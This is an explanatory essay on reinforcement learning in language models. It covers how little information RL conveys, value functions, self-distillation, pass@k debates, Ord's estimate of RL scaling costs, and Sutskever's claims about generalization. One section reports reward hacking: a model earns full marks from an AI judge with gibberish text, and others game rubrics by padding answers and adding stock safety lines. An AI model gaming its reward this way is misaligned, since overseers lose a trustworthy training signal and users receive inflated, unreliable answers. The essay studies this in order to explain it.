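If RL teaches a model only a few bits, a very small part of the model should be able to hold them. Researchers can test this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added numbers, called an adapter, whose size is determined by its rank. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran such tests in 2025. The lead author was John Schulman, who had earlier led the work on PPO.

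Thinking Machines Lab found that in RL on maths problems, training rank-1 adapters, the smallest possible, worked as well as training all the weights. In ordinary training on example texts, small adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, as expected if they had run out of capacity. One of the RL experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. At no more than one bit per attempt, that supplied at most about 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter for the experiment's 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million parameters. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

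The company also gave a short proof of this limit for policy gradient methods such as GRPO. In these methods, each update is a direction multiplied by an advantage, which is a single number. The direction depends on the model and the text it wrote, not on the score, so all of the update's information about which answers earn a reward is in the advantage. If the advantage can take B different values, an episode provides at most log B bits, however large the model. The proof does not cover algorithms that also learn to predict what happens after each action. Such an algorithm could extract much more from an episode, and Sutton's preferred design includes a part that does this.

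The experiment was not very demanding, since 3 million parameters can easily hold 320,000 bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) set a much tighter limit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and allowed only 13 numbers to change. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with RL, but only to 83% when the model learned to imitate worked solutions. With 120 numbers, accuracy reached 95% with RL and 84% with imitation.

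The 13 numbers adjust how strongly the model uses patterns already in its weights and contain no mathematics themselves. Morris and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen similar problems in pre-training. The paper elsewhere lists the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, so part of the gain may come from learning to give answers in the expected form. Results on harder problems are more informative. Training 196 numbers gave this model 87% of the improvement that came from training all its weights, averaged over six sets of maths problems. Training 196 numbers gave only 29% for a version of Qwen that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics.

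*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* explains the difference between RL and imitation much as Millidge later did. When a model tries the same problem many times, whatever affects the score stands out, and the remaining variation cancels out. A model that imitates a worked solution has no score, so it has to store the wording along with the method. The experiments support the premise that RL conveys little information, but they weaken the conclusion that it must therefore achieve little. Whether such small changes can add abilities that the model lacked is a separate dispute.

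### Value functions

Researchers have tried to help models learn more from each episode in three main ways: estimating progress with a value function, scoring each step, and having the model review its own work. A value function would address Karpathy's complaint most directly. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model makes a mistake, corrects it and finishes with the right answer. The paper's value function penalizes only the mistake and credits the correction.

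Such estimates have been disappointing in language models, and two papers from 2026 offer explanations. To judge a half-finished solution, a value function has to account for both the right answer and how this particular model is likely to continue. Manvi and colleagues argue that the unfinished text alone is hardly enough to determine both. They therefore gave the value function other attempts at the same problem, together with their scores. The end of the attempt being judged has to be withheld, because otherwise the value function would predict the score perfectly, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing. With the other attempts as input, the value function became more accurate and the model improved faster.

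In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to how value functions usually compute their estimates, which is to read the text and produce a number immediately. The researchers trained value functions of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often one fixed model would succeed. The larger ones were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and the results depended heavily on the random starting conditions. The researchers cite a theoretical explanation that some value functions require a long sequence of calculations, but a model that answers immediately can perform only a limited number, whatever its size.

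The alternative value function writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. It also receives a few facts about the model it is judging, such as its size and average success rate. Even OpenAI's GPT-5 judged another model's chances of success poorly without such facts. In maths training, models trained with the new method learned more from each attempt than those trained with GRPO-style methods, and kept improving after the others had levelled off. Learning more from each attempt doesn't mean the method needs less compute for the same result, because the value function also has to generate text.

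Sutskever expected value functions to return, and academic researchers, at least, are working on them. *TPPO* (2026) proposes one version and lists three others from 2025 and 2026.

### Scoring each step, and cheating the judge

The second approach, process supervision, scores a model's work as it goes along. Patel asked Karpathy why it had not replaced the single score at the end. Karpathy replied that checking a final answer is simple, but nobody has a reliable automatic way to give credit for a partial solution. Laboratories therefore use another language model as the judge, and the model in training learns to fool it.

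Karpathy described a case in which a model's reward suddenly jumped to the maximum, as though it had solved all of mathematics. Its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The model judging them had no such text in its training data and happened to give it full marks. Trainers can add the example to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the new judge will have other weaknesses, and Karpathy thought there was no end to them. He guessed that a judge might be usable for 10 or 20 training steps but not for 100 or 1,000.

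Tests from 2026 suggest that he was right about the cheating but too pessimistic about how soon it ruins training. The tests mostly used rubrics, lists of criteria that an AI judge applies to a finished answer, so they are only indirect evidence about scoring individual steps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against a panel of reference judges. On medical questions, about 39% of the weak judge's new credits were undeserved at first, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. The strong judge's share stayed between 15% and 28% across medicine and science, with no upward trend. The model trained with the weak judge made no real improvement after step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when the run ended.

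A good judge does not make up for bad criteria in a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a judge with a rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About nine tenths of the rubric's marks were for mentioning particular things, so the trained model wrote longer answers and made more claims, whether or not they were correct. It could also earn safety marks by adding a standard line about seeing a doctor.

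Researchers have begun to automate the repairs that Karpathy described. In *RubricArmor* (2026), an attacking model looks for an answer that earns full marks despite a serious defect. An independent judge confirms the defect, and the system revises the rubric. This finds weaknesses in the rubric before the model in training does, but only those that the judge can recognize.

A mistaken value function is less dangerous than a mistaken judge. Shan and colleagues point out that a value function serves as a baseline, the expected result that training compares with the actual one. An inaccurate baseline makes training noisier, but on average training still pushes the model toward correct answers. A judge's score is what the model is trained to maximize, so the model will learn to exploit any error it finds in the score.

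### Training on reviewed attempts

Karpathy hoped most for a method in which the model reviews its own solutions, as people do. In October 2025 he told Patel that he had seen papers on the idea, but that none had convincingly shown it to work at the scale of a leading laboratory. Three months later, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presented a method close to the one he described.

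The model first attempts a task, such as writing a program, and receives feedback in words, for example an error message that names the line where the program crashed. The same model then reads its attempt again with the feedback in front of it. It writes nothing new. For each token in the attempt, the training program compares the probability that the model gives it with and without the feedback:

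advantage of a token = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

If the feedback makes a token look like a mistake, the token's probability falls and its advantage is negative. Each token now has its own advantage. The limit of about one bit per episode no longer applies, because an error message contains far more information than a pass-or-fail result. The model can also learn from a problem it has never solved, which GRPO cannot do.

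On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. When there was no feedback in words, Hübotter and colleagues showed the model one of its own successful attempts instead. On tests of science questions and software tool use done this way, the method averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%. On biology questions, however, GRPO was ahead after five hours, 59.9% to 56.8%.

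Seven months later, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues at Salesforce found that similar methods could fail badly. In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (2026), they trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on maths problems with feedback from another AI model. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME was between 24.2% and 33.9% across five versions of the training, compared with 64.2% for ordinary GRPO, which used only the final answer.

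The token scores were almost useless as a measure of quality. In randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt, the correct one scored higher 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the comparison measures how a hint changes the model's choice of words, not whether those words lead to the right answer. A correct solution can score lower because it phrases a step differently from the hint. More than half of the total weight also fell on the tenth of tokens where the model was least certain.

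On biology questions, in contrast, the scores distinguished correct from incorrect attempts well, and training with them worked. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend this check before training. They also list several 2026 methods that combine token scores with the ordinary reward for a correct answer, with reported gains. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) notes that judging each token separately can miss consequences of an early decision that become clear only much later, and proposes a correction that takes later tokens into account.

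The success on LiveCodeBench and the failure on the AIME both come from models with at most about 20 billion parameters. Karpathy had asked for proof at the scale of a leading laboratory, but he also said that such laboratories publish little, so outsiders may not know if one already has it.

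## Whether more reinforcement learning adds new abilities, and at what cost

Morris and colleagues raised a model's maths score by changing only 13 numbers, which suggests that most of the skill was in the model before RL began. If this holds generally, RL makes models more reliable without teaching them anything new. In an October 2025 essay, Ord instead asked how much performance companies get for each further increase in RL compute. Whether RL teaches new skills doesn't determine whether companies can afford to keep scaling it.

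### Counting successes over many attempts

To find out whether a model could already solve a problem before RL, researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@32 of 48% and a pass@256 of 99%.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems on any one attempt, and RL turns it into a model that always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Its average pass@1 rises from 2% to 60%, while its pass@256 falls from 99% to 60%. The trained model is much more useful to somebody who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve four of the problems, however many attempts it gets.

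Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RL. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were ahead when given few attempts, but the starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

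The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

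In the first 150 steps, pass@1 more than doubled and pass@256 hardly changed. After that, the model kept improving on its training problems, but it gained little on new ones and its pass@256 fell further.

Before RL training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. After RL training, it solved 19, all of them among the original 23. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, raised the whole pass@k curve, meaning the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods help a model find solutions it could already produce. They left open whether much more RL would change this.

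### What pass@k can and cannot show

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one within 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k doesn't distinguish ability from luck when k is large and there are few possible answers. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school maths problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 problems it rarely solved. On the AIME, it had one for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing code that passes every test is almost impossible. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the result, although they checked only small samples by hand.

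Failure is harder to interpret, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Qu (2026) points out in *Primitives and Paths* that no finite number of attempts can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. With enough attempts, though, even random typing would produce any proof. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts one allows.

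A high pass@256 is also useful only to someone who can recognize the right answer among 256 attempts. A programmer with good tests can do that, but a client seeking legal advice usually cannot. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated attempts are most valuable on problems a model rarely solves. RL that removes those rare solutions makes repeated attempts less useful, even as pass@1 improves.

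### Studies that report new abilities

One reply to Yue and colleagues, who had stopped their own run at 450 steps, was to train for longer. ProRL, a 2025 study described in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, or 16,000 GPU-hours. The study reported solution strategies beyond those of the starting model, and its model rivalled larger ones on some tests. But a model this small has a lot of room to improve, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

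Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why pass@256 can fall even while a model learns something new. RL often uses eight attempts per problem. If one of them succeeds, the pass rate is probably around one in eight, and pass@256 for that problem is already practically 100%. More training on the problem cannot raise it further, but it does make the model's solutions less varied, so the model can lose rare successes on other problems. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%, averaged over two of the harder tests.

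During this training, the model began solving some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. A few of the newly solved problems may be luck, for the reason just given. Still, a drop in the total number of problems the model can solve does not prove that it has learned nothing new.

Chen and colleagues then gave the most weight to problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from these, but the new method penalizes every failed attempt, which pushes the model away from what it has already tried. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, whereas GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The gain is only three problems, because the contest has 30. On the other three tests, pass@256 changed by no more than half a point, so the method mainly prevented losses.

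Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found larger gains when models also learned from a teacher's solutions. Across five models, ordinary RL changed average pass@256 by −0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The researchers then ran three rounds of training in which the model first studied a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability, and then did RL. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. A very small amount of teaching can therefore extend what RL achieves, but the new material came from the teacher.

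### Combining steps that a model already knows

Experiments with artificial tasks offer more control because researchers decide exactly what a model has seen. Qu describes one from 2025 by Yuan and colleagues, who taught models two functions, f and g, but never showed them the combination f(g(x)). The models learned to combine the functions through RL, and the skill carried over to new settings. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, models that practised chains of three to five algebra problems with RL improved only if their earlier training had included chains of two. Without that training, RL did not help, even though the models could solve each part separately.

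Qu's explanation is that RL works only if a model sometimes produces a complete solution by chance. Some of the three small models Qu tested could perform every step reliably but learned nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps, given beforehand, was enough to make RL effective. This is expected with GRPO, since a problem provides no training signal when every attempt fails. The component skills matter too. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that had these skills before RL gained an advantage that persisted up to 512 attempts. When models lacked them, the version without RL caught up within 32 attempts.

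Making a model's existing skills more reliable can also let it do tasks that it couldn't do in practice before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed about once in 13 attempts, without having learned any new step.

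This makes Yue and colleagues' conclusion weaker for long tasks. They tested problems that a starting model can solve within a few hundred attempts, but the starting model may never succeed at a task that takes several hours.

Studies of models' internals have also reached different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in RL but a clear link by the end. These results are compatible because the first concerns arithmetic errors and the second concerns a small set of features found elsewhere in the model.

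On short problems, ordinary RL mostly makes existing abilities reliable. It can also add new combinations of skills when the model occasionally completes one by chance. The experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. AI systems solved open mathematical problems in 2026, but that doesn't settle the question either, because we can't tell from a proof which stage of training made it possible.

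### Ord's estimate of the cost

Even if RL only makes a model reliable, it saves users from paying for hundreds of attempts. Ord wanted to know how fast such benefits grow as companies spend more.

Ord separated two effects of RL. A trained model gives better answers of the same length, and it can also make good use of much longer reasoning. In an early reasoning model, he found that most of the improvement came from longer reasoning, which used about 30 times as many tokens. The model has to generate those extra tokens every time it is used.

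Ord started with two OpenAI charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, one plotted against RL compute and the other against the compute used for reasoning. He took both horizontal axes to be logarithmic and to cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, longer reasoning raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. In a chart from the launch of OpenAI's next model, o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, which fitted this estimate.

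Ord then compared RL with pre-training. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. He cited two estimates, one of them from the research group Epoch AI, that such an increase is worth about as much as 1,000 times more reasoning. Since RL needs twice as many factors of ten as reasoning does, he arrived at a factor of a million:

| Improvement | Through longer reasoning | Through more RL |
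|---|---|---|
| Roughly from o1 to o3 | 3 times | 10 times |
| From 20% to 80% on the AIME | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One GPT generation | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Ord estimated that companies had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, and a chart from the launch suggested that RL had used about as much compute as pre-training. Ord calculated that improving Grok 4 by one GPT generation through RL alone would require replacing every GPU with five data centres as large as the original, and that training would then use five years of the world's electricity production.

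The figure of a million is the weakest part of the estimate, because it combines two rough conversions and small errors in the exponents change the result enormously. If RL needed one and a half times as many factors of ten as reasoning, instead of twice as many, the figure would fall to about 30,000, which would still be far too expensive. The claim that the cheap increases were nearly over is much safer, since it depends only on RL having become a large part of the training budget.

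### Replies to Ord

One reader objected that longer reasoning cannot replace RL. The reader argued that a model without RL soon stops benefiting from extra thinking time, so nobody could match Grok 4 by letting its pre-trained version think 100 times longer, and that RL raises the level at which reasoning stops helping. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive and said most of its benefit came from this. He also conceded that he had suggested more strongly than he intended that companies might no longer have a good way to make models more intelligent by spending more on computing.

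Ord and the reader still disagreed about which customers would pay more. The reader expected more RL to let models complete longer and more valuable tasks, and customers to pay more for them. Ord thought this might happen in some industries, such as programming, but doubted it would with consumers. Many consumers paid about a dollar a day, and he could not see that rising a thousandfold.

Another reader objected that Ord's explanation, which linked the shallow slope of the RL line to how little a model learns from each attempt, was incomplete. If RL were less efficient than pre-training by a constant factor, its line would shift sideways and keep the same slope. The line flattens only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. The reader suggested that longer attempts could have this effect, since each one still receives a single score. Ord agreed that this was part of the explanation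 and pointed to R1-Zero, whose attempts grew longer roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Total compute therefore grew with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allowed only ten times as many steps. That could halve the slope, but it does not account for all of the difference Ord had estimated between RL and pre-training.

The same reader expected better tasks to help. While RL budgets were small, adding compute was cheaper than creating new training problems, so models may have practised too much on too few problems, as the Qwen model in the table above seems to have done. Once compute becomes expensive, companies have more reason to pay for new tasks. The reader guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many factors of ten in added compute as pre-training for the same gain, while Ord's figures imply three times as many. On the reader's guess,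 matching the gain from one GPT generation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute.

Experiments from 2026 support the point about tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing maths problems into two-part problems and used them for RL. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69% on three-part problems, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%. The three-part problems resemble the training problems, but scores on standard tests also improved. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that RL on tasks combining several skills improved performance on such tasks, while RL on the separate skills improved it little or not at all.

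### Measured curves and their ceilings

Ord had to read his numbers off OpenAI's charts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by researchers from Meta and several universities, reports new experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Its S-shaped curve has the formula

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

where C is the RL compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. For the study's best recipe, B was about 2. At that value, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes nine times as much compute, and there is little left to gain afterwards.

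Nine is far below Ord's 10,000, but the two figures measure different things. The formula applies to one model trained on one fixed set of problems, and the researchers tested it on 1,000 problems held back from that set. Ord compared progress on a public contest across OpenAI's o1 and o3, and the company may have changed much more than the amount of compute between the two. In one respect the S-curve is worse news than Ord's straight line, because it levels off at a ceiling where more compute brings no further improvement.

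The ceiling can move, however. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Increasing the limit on each attempt from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. Many other popular refinements mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. The starting model also mattered a great deal. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. This supports the critics of Ord who expected RL to improve performance more on better starting models, though pre-training a larger model also takes more compute.

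The curves predicted results well over short ranges. The researchers fitted one to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its results at 100,000. That is only a doubling, whereas Ord was extrapolating by a factor of a million.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026) reported that there was still little work on the subject. It found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for RL follow power laws in compute. These laws help a company plan a larger run, but they don't predict how much better the resulting model will be.

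The companies have disclosed more about how much RL they use than about how much it improves their models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* puts R1-Zero's RL at 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training. It cites OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3, and xAI for a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Ord noted that companies often keep the training curves of their best models confidential. Without those curves, outsiders cannot check his estimate for the models where it matters most.

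## Whether models generalize worse than people

Ord's estimates concern the price of further progress. Sutskever thought current methods also had a fault that more money would not fix. He told Patel that the most fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

The claim that models generalize worse than people covers at least four things. Sample efficiency is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Transfer is how much learning one task helps with a different one. Robustness is whether a learner that can do a task gets it right every time, even when the task changes slightly. Teachability is whether it can learn from explanation and example, without a program that scores each attempt. A learner can be good at one of these and bad at another. A chess program may need millions of games to learn and be useless for anything else, yet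 rarely blunder. A person can learn a card game in ten minutes and still make simple mistakes an hour later.

### Two students

Sutskever began with the puzzle that models did very well on hard tests but seemed to have little effect on the economy. He described a user asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model introduced a second bug, and when the user pointed this out, it brought back the first.

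Sutskever offered Patel two possible explanations. One was that RL might make models too single-minded to notice obvious things. The other concerned the choice of training tasks. People have to design every RL task, whereas pre-training needs all the text, so nobody has to choose it. Sutskever had heard that all the companies had teams designing RL tasks, and he suspected that these teams took inspiration, perhaps unintentionally, from the tests on which they wanted the next model to do well.

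Practising for the tests would explain the puzzle only if it did little to improve other work. Sutskever illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, but more so, because companies collect every competition problem ever set and generate variations.

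Sutskever's comparison is persuasive partly because of how he chose the students. Anyone who does very well after 100 hours is obviously talented, so we expect more of that student. The comparison shows that a high score means less when the learner has practised heavily for the test, but not that the other student's extra 9,900 hours did any harm. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours, Sutskever answered only that such people have "it".

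Sutskever gave no evidence that companies base their training tasks on tests, but job advertisements do show that they pay to train models on very specific tasks. Patel's June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, mentions openings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings. Patel estimated that hundreds of experts or more contribute to each skill.

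### The argument from evolution

An obvious reply is that people have a head start from evolution. Sutskever accepted this for some skills. He remembered recognizing cars at the age of five, well enough to drive, he thought, although a five-year-old has seen little of the world. He also cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun's point that people learn to drive in about ten hours. Our ancestors all needed to see and move, so evolution may have built in much of what driving requires. But he didn't think this explained everything, and his argument can be set out in four steps:

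1. Evolution can prepare people only for tasks that mattered to their ancestors for a very long time.
2. Mathematics and programming are too recent.
3. People nevertheless learn them quickly and do them reliably.
4. So people must have a better general method of learning.

Sutskever agreed with Patel that models were already better than the average person at mathematics and programming, but he claimed that people are better at learning both subjects.

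The third step holds only if one counts examples instead of years. Most people take about a decade to learn school mathematics, and many never become reliable at it. But a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while R1-Zero made 16 attempts at a question every time it came up.

The first step is weaker because, although evolution did not prepare anyone for algebra, it may have prepared people to use language, plan ahead and follow rules. People then invented mathematics and programming languages to suit human minds. If so, people learn algebra quickly partly because they inherited general abilities.

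Patel answers arguments from evolution by pointing out that the genome is small, as he did with Karpathy. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he puts it at about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes. A genome that size could still encode a good starting structure, and Patel himself thinks that evolution found the right settings and loss functions, which define what the brain tries to get better at.

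Sutskever also said he had no satisfactory explanation of how evolution makes people care about their standing in society, which no sense organ can detect. This makes the first step of his argument harder to defend, because if genes can encode that concern by some unknown route, it is hard to be sure what they cannot encode. The argument does give a reason to think that people have something models lack, but it doesn't show whether that is a learning method somebody could write down or a large collection of inherited tendencies.

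Sutskever would not spell out the missing principle, but he thought a value function was part of it, since a learner driver can sense at once how badly things are going. He suggested that emotions may supply some of this. He had read about a man who lost all emotion through brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but needed hours to choose a pair of socks. Sutskever also mentioned a possible obstacle: neurons may do more computing than people assume.

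### Whether childhood is a fair comparison

Patel's June essay quantifies the difference in sample efficiency. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million by adulthood. Companies train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as much text as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion gets a million times as much.

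People also take in data through sight, hearing and touch. Patel estimated that counting this data would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which could cut the ratio to as little as a hundred. But he argued that the extra data can't be what makes people intelligent, because blind people and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. Their intelligence shows that a person can do without one of these senses, but not that a person could do without both and learn from text alone, as early language models did.

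Another objection is that pre-training has to stand in for evolution as well as childhood. Sutskever told Patel that it is meant to do the work of both and that he knew of no real human equivalent. He added that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply. Patel's better reply is that, even after pre-training, a model needs enormous amounts of practice for each new skill, while an educated programmer does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language.

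Perhaps models are just too small. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel guessed that frontier models have around 5 trillion parameters. Larger models do learn more from the same text. To see how much more, Patel used the formula from the Chinchilla experiments, which has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

loss = floor + A / N^α + B / D^β

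The fitted exponents are about 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. When a company divides its compute optimally between model size and training text, the N term is β/α, or 0.82, times the D term. An infinitely large model would have no N term, so its D term could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the loss. The model would then need only about one eighth or one ninth of the text. Patel rounded the saving to a factor of ten, which is far less than 50,000.

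The reduction in data may be larger for the models that companies sell. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, note in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that companies train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than is optimal for their size, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. For a model like that, the N term is much larger than the D term, and by the same formula an infinite model could match it with well under a hundredth of the text. That would close the gap on the lowest estimate that includes the senses, but most of the gap in words would remain. Nobody has tested the formula on anything close to an infinite model.

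### Better data or better learners

Patel doubted that companies had made much progress on sample efficiency in recent years and thought they had mostly given models more and better data. As evidence, his essay cites Epoch AI's finding that open models were only four months behind the best closed ones. He argued that competitors can train on a model's answers but can't copy its hidden training tricks, so the tricks can't matter much. This evidence is suggestive at best, since rivals can also learn the tricks by reading the same papers and hiring one another's staff.

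He and Han tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known recipe for building a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

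| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Saving per year | Saving over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Better text | 1.51 times | 12.0 times |
| Better model recipe | 1.24 times | 3.7 times |
| Both together | 1.57 times | about 15 times |

Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent. If the two had fully independent effects on compute, using both would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 44, not 15, so they appear to overlap a good deal.

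The study measures compute, not sample efficiency, but it supports Patel's suspicion for pre-training. Much of the improvement came from better filtering of web pages, which improves the training data but not the model's ability to learn from it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that better data explains most progress in AI software. It is uncertain whether this holds for the largest models. Patel and Han point out that small models benefit most from careful filtering, and that many advances in design matter because they make very large training runs possible. They left out text written by models and data commissioned from experts, both of which companies now use heavily.

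### Training once and copying

A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before writing one would never get a job, but a company may be able to afford a model that learns this inefficiently. Patel concedes in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so it can train "ludicrously" inefficiently and still make a profit. He took the AI companies' revenue as a sign that bringing common tasks into training is very valuable.

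The concession covers only tasks that someone has foreseen and can supply examples of. The share of office work that fits this description varies by job. Patel thought that even software engineers regularly face problems far from the training data, and he was willing to bet that demand for software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organization Forethought, considers the worry that companies would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow very rapid AI progress but probably not prevent it.

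### Learning unfamiliar games

Patel's count covers everything a model reads before it starts a new task. Another measure is how much experience it needs with the task itself. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of this kind, defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In March 2026 it launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. At launch, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

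The early failures looked much like what Sutskever had described. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by the two models. The models would identify that a button rotated an object but not work out how that helped. They mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves following the wrong rules. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what clicking did. The same misunderstanding derailed it on the next level, and it never recovered.

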